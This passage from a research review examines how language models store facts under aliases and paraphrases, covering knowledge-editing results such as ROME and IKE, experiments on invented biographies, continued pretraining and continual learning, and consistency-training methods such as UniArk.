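| Llama 2 7B | IKE | 100% | 89% | 93% | 5% |
| Llama 2 7B | MEGA | 99% | 91% | 82% | 64% |

Edits made to Llama 2 with ROME and MEMIT carried over to aliases about three quarters of the time. This would not be expected if the model stored a fact completely separately for each name. If it stored the fact once and could retrieve it equally well from every name, the figure should be higher, at least if the edit changed the stored fact itself. Edits seemed to carry over to aliases somewhat less often than to rewordings, but the two tests used different facts.

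The alias scores are hard to interpret for methods whose edits often failed. SAKE, a sixth method, scored 70% on aliases in GPT2-XL although only 45% of its edits worked. One version of the researchers' own method, which changed only MLP outputs, scored 100% on aliases when just 2 to 5% of its edits worked. This may be because the alias score covers only successful edits, in which case the 100% could come from as few as two edits. The results for ROME are more reliable because nearly all of its edits worked.

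Niu and colleagues ran a similar test with synonyms. For instance, if an edit changes who treats a toothache, the answer should also change for tooth pain. They report that existing methods did even worse on this test than on earlier tests of how well an edit spreads. ROME also failed their symmetry test, in which a model edited to give Rome as Canada's capital should also answer that Rome is the capital of Canada.

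*UNIEDIT* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger dataset, with 311,142 edits based on Wikidata in 25 subject areas. It tests aliases both alone and in combination with other changes, such as reversing the relation. The scores for aliases appear only in a chart, but most methods did worse when a question combined several changes.

UniEdit's overall score for related questions measures how well an edit carries over to aliases, rewordings and questions that need several facts. For Llama 3.1 8B, ROME scored 51.4%, compared with 51.8% for the model before any edit, so on average it didn't help. IKE scored 89.5%. The unedited model's score is high partly because the edits are true facts, some of which it may already have known, and because most answers counted as correct if they were among the model's top five predictions.

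UniEdit's alias test also has a flaw. In one published example, the edit states that "Geotechnical engineering (also known as geotechnics)" is a branch of construction engineering, and the test question is about geotechnics. Because the edit contains the alias, a correct answer doesn't show that the model had already connected the two names.

### Why a failed edit doesn't prove separate storage

How far an edit spreads to other wordings of a fact depends heavily on the editing method. On the same CounterFact facts in GPT2-XL, edits made by fine-tuning carried over to 9% of the rewordings, and edits made by ROME to 80%. The model had stored the original facts the same way in both cases, so the difference must come from the methods. Fine-tuning probably taught the model to complete one sentence and left most of what it knew about the fact unchanged.

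ROME can also miss an alias for a mechanical reason. An MLP layer multiplies its input k by a matrix of weights W, and ROME adds what mathematicians call a rank-one matrix, uvᵀ. The new output is:

(W + uvᵀ)k = Wk + (v·k)u

The vector u is the change that leads to the new answer, and v·k is how much of that change each input receives. If v·k is 1 for the name used in the edit and 0.3 for an alias, the alias receives only 30% of the change, which may not be enough to replace the old answer.

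How much an edit made under one name carries over to an alias depends on how similar the two names' internal states are in the edited layer. In Llama 2, ROME edits layer 5 of 32. If the model only connects the two names in layer 8, the edit can fail to change the answer for the alias, even though both names lead to the same information in later layers.

The model may also not know the alias. If it has never learned that Prince Roger Nelson is Prince, it can't apply news about Prince to him, however it stores facts. IKE scored 1% and 5% on aliases even though the new fact was in the prompt. The weights did not contain the new fact, so how they store it can't explain these scores. The model may have failed to connect the names or relied on the old fact, but the prompt format or the scoring could also be responsible.

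A successful edit is also ambiguous, because it may change answers about other facts. Changing a model's answer about Prince's sibling, for example, should not change its answer about his mother's name. After ROME's edits, answers about such other relations stayed the same only 27% of the time in GPT2-XL and 53% in Llama 2. If an edit disrupts much of what a model has learned about a person, the new answer could appear under an alias even if the two names don't share a single record of the fact.

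A stronger test would start with facts the model gives correctly under both names. Researchers would change each fact once under the canonical name and once under the alias, each time in a fresh copy of the model, and then ask about it under the other name. They would repeat this at different layers and check that other facts about the person stayed the same. If edits spread in both directions only from a certain layer onward, the names probably converge on shared information there. If no edit that left the other facts unchanged spread at any layer, separate storage would be much more likely.

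## Does meeting a fact in more wordings make it easier to recall?

Training text states facts about famous people more often, and in more wordings, than facts about obscure people. The link between popularity and accuracy therefore can't show whether the repetition or the variety helps models recall them. To separate the two, researchers would need some facts that appeared a thousand times in the same sentence, and others that appeared only 20 times but never twice in the same words. Ordinary training text probably contains few clear cases of either.

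The models that Gottesman and colleagues trained on Wikipedia learned the most in the last part of training, so it may also matter when text about a person appears during training.

Controlled training avoids these problems. Researchers write the training text themselves, so they can change the wording while keeping the amount of training the same. They can also invent the facts, which ensures that the model has not learned them elsewhere.

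### Facts in a single wording

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases: On Entity Representations, Storage Capacity, and Paraphrased Queries*, Heinzerling and Inui (2020) tested how many facts a model can store. They wrote one template for each of the 100 most common Wikidata relations and used them to turn up to 10 million facts into sentences. They then trained models to fill in the missing object, and compared three ways of representing it:

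- **Symbolic:** each entity has its own entry in the model's vocabulary.
- **Surface form:** the model spells out the entity's canonical name piece by piece.
- **Continuous:** the model produces a list of numbers, and the entity with the most similar list is the answer.

The table shows how many of 1 million facts a 12-layer model reproduced correctly:

| Representation | 1 million possible entities | 6 million possible entities |
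|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 97% | Too slow to train |
| Surface form | 92% | 90% |
| Continuous | 85% | 79% |

The models did worse on rare entities even though each relation had only one wording, so how often an entity appears seems to matter even without varied wording. With the continuous representation, the entities in most of the errors had a median of 3 appearances, while most correct answers involved entities with more than 100. Part of the difference may come from guessing, because an entity that is the answer to many questions is also a good default answer.

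Heinzerling and Inui then changed the wording. They took RoBERTa-base, which had already learned from ordinary text, and trained it on 100,000 sentences of the form "S was born in O". They added 100,000 sentences about where people died, so that the model could not succeed by linking each person with a single place. It learned 98% of the facts, but often failed to give the birthplace under another wording:

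| Wording of the query | Correct birthplaces |
|---|---|
| Same as in training | 98% |
| Same, with an ellipsis added | 95% |
| Same, with an exclamation mark added | 90% |
| "S, who is from O" | 35% |
| A question | 32% |
| "S is from O" | 20% |
| Other wordings, including some with misleading details | 3–13% |

These figures limit how consistent the model can be. Its answers to "S was born in" and "S is from" can match only if both are right, which is true for at most 20% of people, or both are wrong, which is true for at most 2%. The two wordings can therefore agree for at most 22% of people, even though the model had learned nearly every birthplace.

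Some of the wordings are not exact paraphrases, since people may say they are from a town where they grew up but were not born. Others mention a death to mislead the model. The 32% for the question is probably a better guide to the effect of wording alone.

After further training on 5 to 50 sentences in a similar new wording, or up to 500 in a less similar one, the model could use the wording to recall facts about most of the 100,000 people. It had learned what the wording meant from examples about a few of them.

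RoBERTa's earlier training on ordinary text also helped. A version without that training also learned the 200,000 sentences, but it got only 1 to 4% of birthplaces right under the least similar wordings, even after 500 examples. A model thus seems to learn from ordinary text that different phrases can express the same relation, which helps it use facts it has seen in only one wording.

### Invented biographies

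Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, varied the training text itself. They invented 100,000 people and gave each a date of birth, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. A program wrote six sentences about each person, choosing from about 50 templates for each kind of fact. One biography begins with Anya Briar Forger's birth on October 2, 1996, and later mentions her work at Meta Platforms.

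They trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on the biographies, then trained it further on questions and answers about half of the people. The test was whether it could answer the same kinds of question about the other half:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings in the same fixed order | 41% |
| One, with the facts in a random order | 4.4% |
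| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Every run used the same training settings, so longer training does not explain the better results. The model did learn the single biographies. It could predict the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy when it read the biography from the beginning, but it couldn't use most of those facts to answer a question.

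The order of the sentences mattered more than their wording, partly because the model could use earlier facts, as well as the name, to predict later ones. In the single biographies, the date of birth always came straight after the name, and the model answered 33% of questions about it correctly but did poorly on questions about other facts. By the time the model reached the employer, it had also read the person's date of birth, birthplace, university and subject.

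Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact from the model's internal state, to test how early in a biography a fact could be identified. When the model had been trained on one biography per person, a probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the model reached the words just before the employer's name, where the probe succeeded almost every time. When the model had been trained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, the probe succeeded almost every time before the model had read any of the six facts.

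The model trained on single biographies had learned something like "the person born on October 2, 1996, who studied at MIT, worked at Meta", while the model trained on varied ones had linked Meta directly to Anya Briar Forger. A question about her employer gives only her name, so only the direct link helps to answer it.

A second type of probe supports this explanation. It read the facts from the model's state after an input that contained only a name, and its success closely followed the model's accuracy on questions. This also fits Geva and colleagues' account of recall, in which the model first adds a subject's attributes to the state of its name. Varied training text may make that first step possible.

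A model trained on only one biography per person did much better when its training text included questions and answers about half of the people from the start. It then correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half. Commercial models are also trained on many questions and answers, so they may recall a fact seen in just one wording more easily than the 9.7% result suggests.

The results don't fully apply to models like BERT, which read in both directions. One such model did well on dates of birth and subjects of study but struggled with the other facts, however varied the text was. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that such a model tends to link a hidden word to its neighbours instead of to the person. For example, it may link "Bellevue" to its state.

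They also asked only one form of question about each fact, so they measured accuracy and not paraphrase consistency. Still, if the model can recall a fact from the name alone, its answer should depend less on the words that follow the name.

### Does variety help larger, newer models?

Extra paraphrases seem to help much less for models that have already been trained on trillions of words. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) continued training OLMo 2 models on 36 scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports published after the models' original training data ended. They compared repeating the original documents with adding nine paraphrases of each. They also tried reformulations, which presented the same content as a blog post, a textbook chapter, or questions and answers.

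Each version of the training text contained the same number of tokens about the documents. These are the results of a multiple-choice test for the 7-billion-parameter model, under conditions close to its original training:

| Added training text | Facts stated in the documents | Conclusions drawn from them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Originals, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
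| Originals, paraphrases and reformulations | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Reformulations only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrases made no clear difference. The gap between the second and third rows is smaller than the standard error of each score, which is about 0.7 points with 4,515 questions about stated facts. Reformulations did better, although they contained the words of the correct answers less often than the originals did. Reformulating text as questions and answers worked about as well as reformulating it as textbooks and blog posts, so the gain can't come just from training on the test's format.

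But the result depends on how recall is tested. When the model had to complete a sentence with the exact phrase, training on reformulations alone made the right phrase, on average, only about a seventh as probable as training on repeated originals did. Mixing all the types of text gave the best results on that test. The model learned fairly little overall, because its best score for stated facts was only 8 points above the untrained model's.

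Paraphrases were more useful when batches, the sets of texts a model processes before each adjustment of its weights, were small. In small batches, repeating the same document helped for about 20 repetitions, after which performance on conclusions dropped sharply. With paraphrases, performance kept improving for about 40. With larger batches, which contained more unrelated text, plain repetition did not cause this drop, and paraphrases lost most of their advantage.

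Lee and colleagues use this to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Chang and colleagues, who used batches of 2,048 texts, reported in 2024 that paraphrases harmed factual learning, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li, who used batches of 96, found large gains. But batch size can't be the whole explanation. Lee and colleagues found that paraphrases slightly harmed their 1-billion-parameter model and helped only from 7 billion parameters, yet the GPT-2-style model that gained from varied biographies had 124 million. That model was trained from scratch and had no other text from which to learn that two wordings can mean the same thing.

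Experiments with artificial data in *Facts in Stats* (2025) offer some support for this explanation. Training on text with little variety impaired factual generalisation, but the model could still learn to generalise if researchers gave it the embeddings of a model trained on more varied text. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter a model. The rest of the model seems to need less variety once the embeddings contain what varied text teaches.

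### Learning one fact after another

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on invented facts, one at a time. One fact was that Zorvathine, an imaginary metal, melts when cooled below −10 °C. One training method repeated a statement of the fact in two fixed formats, while the other used 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

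After repeated statements alone, the models could usually state the new fact and answer a paraphrased question about it. They had much more trouble using it, for example to work out whether a container made of Zorvathine would stay solid if it held liquid nitrogen. A lenient score, which accepted answers that only stated the relevant fact, was 26 to 28 points higher than a strict one. With varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. More repetition did not close the gap, but 24 varied prompts that only asked the model to recall or rephrase the fact reduced it from 27.4 to 5.4 points.

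The difference was larger after the model had learned 20 facts in a row. It correctly answered 1% of questions about the first 19 when every fact came as a repeated statement, and 46% when each came with varied examples.

O'Neill and colleagues then tested whether this depended on the variety of text about the older fact or about the newer ones. They taught a model one fact, followed by ten others, and asked about the first:

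| How the model learned the first fact | Next ten facts repeated | Next ten facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statement | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

Only the text about the later facts made a clear difference to accuracy on the first fact. Varying the text about the first fact changed its later accuracy by −2.4 points (95% confidence interval −9.2 to 4.1). A model can therefore lose access to a fact because of how it learns other facts, even if it was trained on many wordings of that fact.

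In 54 cases where a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about the first fact, the researchers measured the log-probability the model still assigned to a sentence stating that fact. A median of 69% of the original increase remained. Training on one sentence at a time may disrupt how a model answers questions more than it erases what the model has learned.

Many of these facts contradict what the model has already learned, unlike most facts about obscure people. For example, a model can learn where an unknown painter was born without having to unlearn how metals behave.

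### Training models to give matching answers

Another approach is to reward a model for treating different wordings alike. The penalty that Elazar and colleagues added to BERT's training compares its answers to each pair of wordings. If Q and R are the probabilities that it gives the candidate answers under two wordings, the penalty for that pair is:

D(Q‖R) + D(R‖Q), where D(Q‖R) = Σ Q(o) × ln[Q(o) / R(o)]

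The sum runs over all the candidate answers o. Suppose BERT gives Edinburgh 70% and London 30% under one wording, but 40% and 60% under another. The two terms are 0.18 and 0.19, so the penalty is about 0.38.

They trained BERT-base on three relations (original language, named after and original network) and tested it on 25 others:

| Further training | Accuracy | Agreement | Consistent accuracy |
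|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 58.2% | 27.3% |
| Predicting hidden words, with the penalty | 47.4% | 64.0% | 33.2% |
| Predicting hidden words only | 46.9% | 60.9% | 30.9% |
| Penalty only | 16.9% | 80.8% | 9.1% |

Agreement rose even on relations that the model had not trained on, but the penalty caused only about half of the 6-point rise. Almost 3 points came from ordinary training on sentences built from the three relations' templates. The standard deviation between relations fell only from 23.9 to 22.9 points, so the training raised average agreement without making it much more even across relations.

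With the penalty alone, a model can make its answers match by ignoring the subject. *UniArk* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2024) tries to prevent this kind of shortcut directly. It adds small trainable layers, called adapters, to BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, leaves the original weights unchanged, and changes the training in two ways. The first change hides the subject or the object and trains the model to give the most likely candidates equal probabilities, so that the template alone doesn't favour any answer. The second combines the model's prediction for a sentence with its predictions for the same sentence after "It is true that" and "It is false that", counting the last one negatively.

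To test wordings that the models had not trained on, they used ParaRel and a new collection, ParaTrex, for which GPT-3.5 wrote an average of 38 templates per relation. BERT-large's agreement on ParaRel was 46.6% without further training, 65.2% with ordinary adapters and 71.3% with UniArk. For RoBERTa-large, it rose from 28.3% to 60.4% and 63.4%. (Elazar and colleagues had reported 61.1% for BERT-large, but they limited the candidate answers, whereas here the model could answer with words such as "It".)

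Most of the improvement therefore came simply from training on the relations. But UniArk did reduce guessing. When the subject was hidden, BERT-large gave the right answer 12.8% of the time with ordinary adapters and 0.04% with UniArk. BERT-large's F1 score for correct answers on ParaTrex also rose from 24.7% to 28.0%, so the extra agreement did not come from repeating wrong answers.

Adding real paraphrases to UniArk's training made almost no difference. Agreement on ParaRel was 71.8% with one extra wording per relation, 71.9% with two and 71.8% with five. Yang and colleagues tested new facts and wordings, but only for relations the model had trained on, so their results don't show whether UniArk helps with other relations. Both studies used models from 2019 or earlier, and neither shows whether the methods would help current chat models.

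### Rare entities and new names

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether varied text about some people helps a model recall facts about others. They added 100,000 "celebrities" with five reworded and reordered biographies each, while the original 100,000 people had one each. After further training on questions about the celebrities alone, the model's accuracy on the original group was 86.8%, compared with 4.4% without the celebrities. With more natural biographies written by Llama, adding the celebrities raised accuracy from 10.0% to 76.3%.

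The text about the original group was the same in both cases. Training on the celebrity biographies seems to have taught the model to link facts to names, which it then did for everyone. This worked only when the two groups had similar biographies. Replacing the celebrity biographies with text from Wikipedia and books improved the model's English but not its recall of the single biographies.

The test varied only the wording of the biographies, not how often the model saw them, so the group with single biographies doesn't represent long-tail entities well. In the basic experiments, the model went through each single biography at least 540 times, while a real long-tail entity may appear in only a few sentences. Varied text about celebrities can't supply a birthplace that the model has hardly ever seen. The experiment is better evidence about obscure people whose details many websites copy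 from one source.

Repeating a person's name can also help. In the basic biographies, only the first sentence gives the name and the rest use pronouns. With two wordings per person in a fixed order, before reading any of the facts, a probe could identify the employer only 3% of the time. When every sentence repeated the full name, it succeeded 99.6% of the time. A sentence that names Anya Briar Forger pairs her directly with her employer, so the model doesn't have to work out who "she" is, as it does with "she worked at Meta".

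This does not show that the model would recognise her under another name. Allen-Zhu and Li always used the full name in their questions, and Heinzerling and Inui also kept the subject's name the same when they changed the wording. In their consistency training, Elazar et al. and Yang et al. varied the templates but not the names.

Invented biographies would be a good way to test whether models connect aliases. Researchers could give each person a nickname and state some facts only under the full name and others only under the nickname. A single sentence would link the two names for some people, while many differently worded sentences would link them for others. If the model could answer questions that use the nickname about facts stated only under the full name, it would have learned to connect the names. Researchers could also test the people whose names were linked only once, with and without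 the other group in the training text. This would show whether learning some aliases makes others easier to learn.
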